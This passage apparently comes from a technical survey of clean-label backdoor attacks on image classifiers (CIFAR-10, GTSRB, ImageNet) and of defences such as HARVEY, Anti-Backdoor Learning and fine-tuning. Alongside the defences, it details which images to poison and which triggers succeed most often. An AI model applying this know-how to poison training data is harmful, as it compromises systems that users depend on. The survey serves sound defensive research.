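| 1 | 50% | 84% | 97.7% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 69% | 99.4% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 63% | 99.96% |

The last column matches the limit for a dirty-label attack because, to this classifier, an airplane altered to look like a dog is equivalent to a dog labelled "airplane". Strong adversarial noise may therefore work because it has nearly the same effect as a false label, while the label still looks correct to a person. The calculation doesn't reproduce the complete failure with heavy random noise, since in it the attack works much better when the features are erased than when they are untouched. Heavy noise may also have hidden the dogs so well that the network learned to recognise the noise itself.

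### Choosing images that are already hard

An attacker can also poison images that are hard for a network to classify, without first weakening their features. Gao, Li and colleagues proposed this for clean-label attacks in *Not All Samples Are Born Equal* (2023). According to *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025), they measured difficulty by an image's loss, the size of its gradient, and forgetting events, in which a network classifies an image correctly at one point in training and incorrectly later.

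Nguyen and colleagues have since tested the idea with attackers who see only the target class. In their most successful version, they used a network already trained on ImageNet to turn each image into a list of features, then poisoned the images whose features were least like those of the rest of the class. As a control, they poisoned the same number of randomly chosen images with the same trigger. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with airplanes as the target. As before, these rates include target-class images, so about 10% would mean no effect.

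| Network | Trigger | 250 random | 250 hard | 1,000 random | 1,000 hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | BadNets patch | 31% | 90% | 78% | 99% |
| | Blended picture | 29% | 48% | 44% | 68% |
| | Faint sine wave | 50% | 82% | 78% | 90% |
| VGG19 | BadNets patch | 63% | 83% | 80% | 88% |
| | Blended picture | 17% | 23% | 34% | 55% |
| | Faint sine wave | 22% | 48% | 68% | 80% |

Hard images were more effective than random ones in every row of the table. With ResNet-18 and the BadNets patch, 250 hard images, or 0.5% of the whole training set, were more effective than 1,000 random ones.

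In a test of the *Narcissus* trigger on ResNet-18 with only 25 poisoned images, the attack succeeded 13% of the time when those images were easy, 56% when they were chosen at random and 90% when they were hard. The 13% is barely above the rate for a network without a backdoor, so even a trigger designed to be effective failed when the poisoned images were easy.

The results were weaker on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. With random images, the BadNets patch succeeded about 6% of the time however many images carried it, and nearly all of those successes may be test images that already belonged to the target class. Hard images raised the success rate to 21% at best. For the blended picture and the sine wave, the rate usually rose by 2 to 10 percentage points.

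One way of choosing which images to poison did worse than choosing at random. Nguyen and colleagues trained a network to tell the target sign from 200 classes of everyday photographs, then poisoned the signs with the highest loss. On VGG19, with 10% of the class poisoned, the attack success rate was 20% for the blended picture, compared with 26% for random choice, and 29% for the sine wave, compared with 34%. A sign that is hard to tell from everyday photographs isn't necessarily hard to tell from other signs. Choosing hard images seems to help only if they are hard to tell from the other classes that the final network has to separate.

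Work on text classifiers suggests the same thing. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* reports that choosing examples strategically improves clean-label attacks, while random choice has generally been enough for dirty-label ones.

### Erasing the features

Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-World Scenarios*, studied attackers who control only part of the training data, such as a single class. They used CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, to calculate faint noise that hides an image's class. The noise pushes CLIP towards giving every class the same probability, rather than towards a wrong answer as in the work by Turner's group. This makes it closer to the κ = 0 case in the table.

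The main clean-label test used CIFAR-100 and poisoned 500 images, which is 1% of the training set but every training image of the target class. On VGG-16, adding the erasing noise raised attack success by 187% for the BadNets patch and 150% for a blended picture, compared with the same triggers without the noise. These figures are averaged over five runs and exclude target-class images. They are relative gains, so 187% means that success nearly tripled, which could be a rise from 5% to 14% or from 30% to 86%.

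Overall clean accuracy hardly changed, but with 100 classes, misclassifying every image in one class would lower it by at most one percentage point. Clean accuracy on the target class could therefore have dropped, as it did when Turner and colleagues put the trigger on every training image of a class.

Li, Sun and colleagues attribute the gains to "entanglement", in which a network uses the trigger and the host image's features together to fit a poisoned image. The trigger then works less well when those features are missing at test time. They compared three attacks on CIFAR-10, each with 1,000 poisoned images, or 2% of the whole training set. Success was highest when the attacker relabelled images from many classes, lower with relabelled images from a single other class, and lowest with correctly labelled images of the target class. The labels in the single-class attack were also false,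 so a false label doesn't guarantee the best result, and variety among the host images also seems to help.

Erasing features also helped on CIFAR-100 when the attacker relabelled images from many classes. The extra weight that training gives to badly classified images doesn't easily explain this. A dog's features make the label "airplane" harder to fit, so removing them should reduce the image's influence on the trigger's weight. In the linear model, the highest success rate at S = 2 would fall from 99.4% to 69%. Entanglement explains the gain better, because a network can't come to depend on dog features that are no longer there. But erasing slightly lowered the success of two specially designed triggers on MobileNetV2 when the attacker's images came from a different collection than the test images.

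### Leaving the image alone and changing the trigger

The checkerboard attack of Yang and colleagues uses randomly chosen images of the target class and does nothing to weaken their features. They credit its success to a shift that is the same on every image and large compared with the natural variation between images. Their measure of this is the separability between clean images and the same images with the trigger:

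- separability = (α²/2) × δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

Here δ is the pattern, α is its strength and Σ is the covariance of clean images. The measure is half the square of the trigger's length in standard deviations, the quantity that determines attack success in Seddik and Seddik's model. It is therefore higher for a pattern of a given size in a low-variance direction, consistent with the theories of dirty-label attacks. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be alike, so photographs vary little in the direction of a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel.

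Yang's group allows only changes in brightness, although the measure might favour patterns in colour, which can vary even less than brightness. They doubt that colour patterns would be a reliable cue for different kinds of network, so they don't assume that the most separable pattern is always the easiest to learn.

The size of the pixel change doesn't explain the attack's success. A checkerboard that changes all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by 10 levels has a Euclidean length of about 550, while Turner's black-and-white square has a length of about 660 on a mid-grey corner. Yet the checkerboard worked with 20 correctly labelled images, and the square usually failed with 1,250. The two experiments differ in other ways, so they don't show how much of the gap is due to the pattern's direction.

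The attack needed far more poisoned images when the photographs were larger. On 100 classes from ImageNet, it succeeded more than 83% of the time with 520 poisoned images and changes of up to 16 levels. Those images made up 0.4% of the training set, but about 40% of the target class if the classes are the same size. In the CIFAR-10 test, the 20 poisoned images made up 0.4% of the target class.

Triggers that vary from image to image seem harder to make effective. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger* that existing triggers of this kind were ineffective when the attacker poisoned only images of the target class. They attribute this to "antagonistic effects" from the images' true features and to the difficulty of learning such triggers. To address this, they use an attribute of the image's content as the trigger.

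Nguyen's results allow a rough comparison between changing the trigger and changing the host images. With 250 random images on ResNet-18, the best of the three triggers beat the worst by 21 percentage points, while choosing hard images added between 19 and 59 points. On VGG19, the gap between triggers was 46 points, and hard images added between 6 and 26. The BadNets patch was far better than the sine wave on VGG19 but worse on ResNet-18. These results don't show which approach is better in general, and the two can be combined, as in the *Narcissus* test with hard images. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* argues that earlier research overlooked how the choices of images and trigger can reinforce each other.

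### Are weak features really the cause?

Noise that hides an image's class also adds a pattern of its own, and the network might learn from that pattern. Several of Turner's results count against this as the main explanation:

- The test images carried the trigger but no adversarial noise, so the noise couldn't have been what the finished network responded to.
- In a test with dogs as the target, attacks succeeded at every trigger strength above zero once at least 300 images were poisoned. The strengths tested included zero, which leaves only the noise.
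- Images that had passed through the GAN but moved little or not at all towards another class did no better than untouched ones. Traces left by the GAN were therefore not enough.

The noise could also help in another way, such as by disrupting fine detail that would otherwise obscure the trigger. A stricter control would use noise of the same size that left the image just as easy to classify, or made it easier. If weaker class features are the cause, the gain should disappear or reverse. The random-noise test is only a partial substitute because random noise also makes images harder to classify. Another control would add the adversarial noise to some target-class images without the trigger, so that the noise no longer distinguished poisoned images from clean ones.

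Choosing hard images avoids this problem because it adds nothing except the trigger, so the rise from 31% to 90% for the BadNets patch can't be due to noise. But hard images may differ from easy ones in other ways. Some may show unusual views or have plain backgrounds on which a patch stands out, and a few may be mislabelled. Nguyen and colleagues mainly selected images that were unlike the rest of their class, which isn't the same as having weak features. For airplanes, their score correlated at 0.50 with a measure based on a trained network's errors, so the two share only about a quarter of their variation. Poisoning the unusual images also removes them from the clean part of the class, which makes the remaining clean images more alike.

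To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare typical and unusual images that are equally hard to classify, and check that the trigger is equally visible on both.

Altering images and choosing them have different side effects, but both increase attack success, so the host image's content probably has a causal role. It is less certain which property of the content matters. Turner's comparison of the GAN with adversarial noise suggests that conflicting features matter, while the gains from erasing features in a dirty-label attack suggest that it also helps to stop the network from relying on the host image. Graph classifiers may behave differently, since *Boosting Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Graph Classification* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that using adversarial changes to suppress a graph's ordinary features doesn't work on them.

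### Which test images resist the trigger?

The image's own features matter again when the attacker uses the trigger. Turner and colleagues point out that the trigger must then outweigh all the class features of a photograph that may be easy to classify. In a linear classifier, the trigger adds the same amount to every image's score, so it fails on exactly the source images with the highest scores for their true class. In the earlier example with 71% success, these are the other 29%.

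Deep networks don't have to follow this rule so strictly, but it fits Yu and colleagues' tests, where the weak trigger usually failed on photographs. Turner's faint triggers often worked on nearly every image once they were made fully visible, so most of the images on which the faint versions had failed weren't immune to the backdoor.

The same reasoning suggests that a trigger should work best on source classes that the network already tends to confuse with the target. If the target is "automobile", trucks should be easier to misclassify than frogs. The main results in this section average over source classes, so they can't be used to test this prediction. Turner's group shows that success varies with the target class, but each rate combines the other nine classes. A direct test would measure success separately for each source class and for images that a clean network classifies with high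 and low confidence.

When researchers looked at particular source classes, the trigger's success depended heavily on which classes had carried it in training. In Clarke and colleagues' MNIST experiment without extra clean data, the patch rarely worked on digits that had not carried it in training. Gu and colleagues' single-pixel trigger, by contrast, worked almost perfectly for every pair of source and target digits, so any differences in how strongly the digits showed their class had almost no effect.

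## Can defenders use these conditions to find or weaken a trigger?

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that a defender searching a training set for poisoned images can't distinguish a trigger from an ordinary feature without assuming something about the data or the attack. They pasted computer-generated hats onto cat photographs in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged, so someone checking the training set would have found correctly labelled pictures of cats in hats. After training, adding a hat to a picture of something else pushed the network's prediction towards "cat".

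Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to poison anything. Adding a small tennis ball to a picture of a fish can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier output "tennis ball", and adding antlers pushes the predictions of CIFAR-10 networks towards "deer".

Every defence therefore relies on some assumption. Some methods assume that the trigger is small, others that poisoned images form their own cluster inside the network, and others that poisoned images don't help the network classify clean ones.

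### Looking for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. To define strength, they train many networks on random subsets of the data. For a feature such as a red square, g(k) is the average margin on images with the feature when exactly k such images were in the training subset. The strength is the effect of one more:

- s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

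They tested this on CIFAR-10 by adding a red square to 1% of the whole training set and giving those images false labels. The margin on images with the square rose steadily as k increased, while the margin on clean images stayed flat.

A defender doesn't know which feature to measure, so the method estimates how every training image affects every other. For each image z, it fits a list of weights, one per training image. Adding up the weights of the images in a subset predicts the margin on z after training on that subset. If the subset's size is fixed, including one more image with the feature means leaving out one without it, which gives

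- strength ≈ the average, over images z with the feature, of (mean weight of images with the feature − mean weight of images without it)

The poisoned images should then be the group whose members most strongly support one another's labels. Khaddaj and colleagues prove this if the trigger is sufficiently stronger than other features and the weights predict accurately enough. Finding the best group exactly would take too long, so they start from random groups and swap images in and out as long as the group's total support increases. They do this 1,000 times for each group size, remove the 10% of training images that appear most often in the resulting groups, and retrain the model.

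The table gives the share of triggered test images from all classes that a small ResNet still classified correctly. A perfect backdoor would reduce this share to 10%.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Poison fraction | No defence | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label, first setup | 1.5% | 20% | 85% |
| | 5% | 13% | 83% |
| Dirty-label, second setup | 1.5% | 50% | 84% |
| | 5% | 11% | 84% |
| Clean-label with adversarial noise | 1.5% | 76% | 84% |
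| | 5% | 42% | 85% |
| Clean-label without it | 5% | 72% | 84% |
| | 10% | 52% | 85% |

The paper defines the poison fraction as a share of the whole training set, but for the clean-label attacks it is almost certainly a share of the target class. Otherwise the last row would mean poisoning every image in the class, and removing them all would have cost about 10 points of clean accuracy. Clean accuracy actually fell by only two or three points, from about 87% to between 83% and 85%. (In the second row, they removed 20% of the images instead of 10%.)

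The method worked in all eight tests, but an older one did slightly better in six of them and reduced clean accuracy less. The older method assumes that poisoned images don't help the network classify clean ones. It did worst in the last row, where it restored accuracy on triggered images to only 71%. We would expect its assumption to fail there, because correctly labelled images can teach the network something true about their class.

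### When the trigger is not the strongest feature

The argument for the strongest-feature assumption is that a successful attack must raise the margin a lot between zero poisoned images and the full number, so the slope must be steep somewhere. But the method measures the slope at only one point, and the steep part may be elsewhere.

This happened in the second row of the table. Each network trained on a random half of the data, which contained about 1,250 of the 2,500 poisoned images. That was more than enough for the backdoor, so one more image made no difference and the measured strength was zero. The estimated strengths ranked a random poisoned image above a random clean one only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training on 30% of the data instead raised this to 99%. A defender who doesn't know the poison fraction would have to try several subset sizes, and Khaddaj and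 colleagues trained 100,000 networks for each experiment.

A weak trigger causes the opposite problem. Adding another poisoned image has little effect at any point, so some natural feature may be stronger. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that this feature would make a better trigger, so a defence has no reason to flag the planted one instead. That is consistent with their view of triggers as features, but it doesn't help a defender who wants an accurate classifier. They give the example of a rare dog breed, where each additional photograph quickly improves accuracy on that breed. A search for strong features could flag those photographs, and removing them would reduce that accuracy. CIFAR-10 has ten large classes of equal size, so these tests provide little evidence about data sets with many rare kinds of image.

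### Orthogonality and linearity

Other defences inspect or repair the trained network instead of the data. In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested 12 defences against 14 attacks and tried to explain the defences' failures by two properties of the backdoor.

Orthogonality describes how separately the network learns the backdoor and its ordinary task. Zhang and colleagues average the gradient over a batch of triggered images, do the same for clean images, and measure the angle between the two. At 90 degrees, a small step that improves one task leaves the other unchanged, and they count about 70 degrees as orthogonal in a deep network. Their theory treats training as two stages, with the backdoor first. If θ_b and θ_c are the weights after each stage, then for a triggered image x, to a first approximation,

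- output after stage two = output after stage one + ⟨gradient at x, θ_c − θ_b⟩

When the change in the weights is perpendicular to the gradient, the last term is zero, so learning the ordinary task doesn't erase the backdoor. Li and Liu similarly assume that the trigger is perpendicular to the class features, but they compare directions in the image rather than in the network's weights. Being perpendicular should also help a defender remove the backdoor without damaging the rest of the network.

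Linearity describes how simply the network responds to the trigger. Zhang and colleagues pick the neurons that contribute most to the backdoor, add random noise to their inputs, and fit a straight line relating the changes in input and output at each layer. The score is R², the share of the variation that the line explains, so a score of 1 is perfectly linear. They expect high linearity to help methods that detect poisoned images by looking for a separate group inside the network.

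The table shows some of the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that sends images to one class, and a score above 2 flags the network as backdoored. Activation clustering groups training images by their hidden values. Fine-pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean images, and NAD retrains the network with a cleaned copy as its teacher. Several success rates after repair are close to zero, so the calculation must have excluded target-class images.

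| Trigger | Angle | Linearity | Neural Cleanse score | Poisoned images found by clustering | Success after fine-pruning | Success after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 79° | 0.99 | 7.8 | 100% | 2% | 1% |
| Blended picture | 73° | 1.00 | 5.7 | 100% | 6% | 2% |
| LIRA (learned faint noise) | 73° | 1.00 | 2.9 | 98% | 60% | 100% |
| SIG (faint sine wave) | 72° | 0.77 | 1.0 | 100% | 79% | 96% |
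| WaNet (slight warp) | 65° | 0.82 | 0.8 | 100% | 2% | 1% |
| Instagram filter | 62° | 0.82 | 1.3 | 100% | 1% | 2% |
| Reflection | 61° | 0.88 | 1.8 | 0% | 100% | 99% |
| Composite (ordinary features combined) | 43° | 0.68 | 1.6 | 0% | 91% | 94% |

The composite trigger fits the theory best. It has the lowest scores, and all four of these defences failed against it. It is also the most like the hats and tennis balls, because it is made of features that ordinary images already contain.

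For the other triggers, the angle poorly predicts whether a repair will work. The Instagram filter and the reflection have almost the same angle, but fine-pruning and NAD removed one and barely weakened the other. LIRA and the sine wave both have angles above 70 degrees, and neither repair removed them.

Linearity is more useful. On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs the trigger, flagged six of the seven attacks with linearity above 0.9 and none of the six below it. Activation clustering, a statistical method, found nearly all the poisoned images in six of the seven more linear attacks and four of the six less linear ones. Linearity therefore mattered more for Neural Cleanse, although Zhang and colleagues had expected it to matter less for methods that reconstruct the trigger. The 0.9 cut-off isn't universal, since on German traffic signs Neural Cleanse also flagged three of the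 six less linear attacks.

Neither property depended much on what share of the images the attacker poisoned. For the patch, the angle stayed between 78 and 80 degrees at poisoning rates of 1%, 10% and 50%.

### Catching the trigger early

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* tried to train the network so that it wouldn't keep the backdoor. In 2021, Li and colleagues based the method on their observation that networks usually fit poisoned images sooner than clean ones. For the first 20 of 100 epochs, training raises the loss on any image whose loss falls below 0.5. This keeps the loss on most clean images near 0.5, while the loss on many poisoned images drops further. The method then sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss. For the remaining epochs, it trains normally on the rest and raises the loss on the images it set aside.

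With 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set poisoned, this method cut the average success rate of ten attacks from 98% to 8%. Setting aside 500 images was often enough even though 5,000 carried the trigger, presumably because unlearning the trigger on some images weakens the network's response to it on all of them. The method worked less well against blended pictures, where 16% of attacks still succeeded. Li and colleagues suspected that such triggers look too much like natural backgrounds.

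Later tests found larger gaps. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) ran the method on a ResNet-18, and WaNet still succeeded 56% of the time. On Tiny-ImageNet, the blended picture succeeded 99.99% of the time, as if there were no defence, and average clean accuracy across six attacks fell from 57% to 47%. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to CIFAR-10 with no poison. Accuracy dropped from 91% to 70% because the easiest images, which the method unlearns, were clean.

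Networks do not always learn poisoned images before clean ones. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports that they do under strong attacks, with large triggers and many poisoned images, but not under weak ones. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) found that when developers adapt an already trained network, the method can isolate clean images instead of poisoned ones. A likely reason is that such a network starts with useful class features, so it no longer learns the trigger first. The method would make the same error with the small BadNets patch in tests by Wu and colleagues, which the network learned more slowly than clean images.

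Wu and colleagues warn that researchers often test new defences on too few attacks, networks and data sets to check the defences' assumptions. Their benchmark covers 11,492 attack-defence pairings.

### Letting a model learn the backdoor

Several later methods refine how *Anti-Backdoor Learning* isolates images, as *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) describes. Two recent ones go further and deliberately build something that learns the backdoor well.

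Zhao and Wressnegger's method, HARVEY, first trains an ordinary network and keeps the half of the images that it fits best. If that half contains nearly all the poison, the poison fraction nearly doubles. HARVEY then trains a second network on this half while making it unlearn the other half, and uses its losses to split the images more accurately. Each round concentrates the poison further, which should make the trigger even easier to learn. By the end, the network is so biased towards the target class that it also fits most clean images of that class, so HARVEY uses the version from the first round to recover them. It then trains a new network on everything except the suspected poison.

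In the CIFAR-10 tests, most of which had 10% of the training set poisoned, all six attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time after HARVEY removed the images it flagged. On ResNet-18, average clean accuracy was 93.6%, compared with 93.7% without a defence. HARVEY found at least 98.5% of the poisoned images in every ResNet-18 test, but about a third of the images it removed were clean. On Tiny-ImageNet, no attack succeeded more than 0.5% of the time.

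Zhu and colleagues add a branch with only a few layers that runs alongside the main network, from the input image straight to the final classifier. Poisoned images share similar triggers, which this shallow branch can learn to recognise, while the varied features of clean images need the deeper network. After training, the developer deletes the branch. On CIFAR-10 with 10% poison, this reduced the success rates of ten attacks, including four clean-label ones, to about 1% or less. Average clean accuracy was 89.4%, compared with 89.8% without the defence.

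Even with the branch's head start, the main network also learned the backdoor when Zhu and colleagues trained the two parts together without further constraints, and five attacks succeeded 91% of the time on average. They needed four additional loss terms, which push the two parts towards different features and predictions and keep each part learning what it was learning before. The BadNets patch stopped working on the main network even without some of these terms, but WaNet succeeded more than 80% of the time whenever any one was missing. This fits the idea that similarity between triggers makes the separation easy, because WaNet's warp changes each image's pixels differently.

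These are the strongest results so far for defences that exploit a trigger's simplicity, but the main experiments for both methods used thousands of poisoned images. Zhu and colleagues report that their method also works at other poison fractions. HARVEY could be more sensitive to a much smaller number. If only 20 of 50,000 images carry the trigger, even a perfect first split leaves them among 25,000 images, and the second network may not learn the backdoor any better than the first.

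### Disturbing the conditions for a clean-label attack

Yu and colleagues tested six defences against the trigger they designed to meet their theorem's conditions. They used a ResNet-18 and poisoned 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set. The attack success rates they report include target-class images, so a rate of about 10% means the trigger has no effect. The third column gives a rough estimate of the rate for images of other classes, assuming that nearly all triggered images of the target class still get their true label.

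| Defence | Attack success | Approximate success on other classes | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 92% | 91% |
| Adversarial training | 15% | 6% | 83% |
| Data augmentation | 40% | 33% | 91% |
| Filtering out fine detail | 28% | 20% | 88% |
| DP-SGD (limited, noisy gradients) | 12% | 2% | 77% |
| Scale-Up (screening of inputs) | 32% | 24% | 80% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 13% | 3% | 89% |

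Yu and colleagues didn't measure ε, λ or τ under these defences, so any link to the three conditions is an inference. The link is clearest for adversarial training, which adds adversarial noise to the training images, here up to 8 levels out of 255, so that the network learns to classify them anyway. Such a network is more likely to recognise an airplane under the trigger, which undermines condition c1. It can then match the poisoned airplanes to their labels without using the trigger, so learning the trigger does less to reduce the training loss. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 8 points.

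Data augmentation probably works by making the trigger less consistent. The attacker's patterns are as alike as before, but random changes to the images make them differ by the time they reach the network, so they are a less reliable shortcut. Augmentation didn't reduce accuracy, but it was the least effective of the six. In Turner and colleagues' results, it helped a trigger that flips and crops couldn't remove, which suggests why defenders can't rely on it.

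Filtering changes the trigger itself, and removing fine detail should weaken many triggers. Photographs vary little in their fine detail, and the theories of trigger strength predict that a pattern there has a large effect for its size. DP-SGD limits how far any single image can move the weights and adds noise to the updates. This should limit the influence of the few unusual images that may produce most of a clean-label attack's effect, but the loss of 14 points of accuracy shows that it also impedes ordinary learning.

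Fine-tuning on clean data can work without breaking any of the three conditions. It makes the poisoned network behave more like a clean one, so the network no longer fits the poisoned images. The theorem guarantees transfer only when the loss on those images is low. Fine-tuning also reduced the success rates of the seven other clean-label attacks tested to between 10% and 13%, at or near the level of no effect. It offered the best balance of security and accuracy in the table, but the defender needs a trusted set of clean images.

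A backdoor may remain even after defences reduce the original trigger's success rate to chance. Abad and colleagues found that other patterns still produced the target class more than 90% of the time, although some of these patterns may be ordinary adversarial noise.
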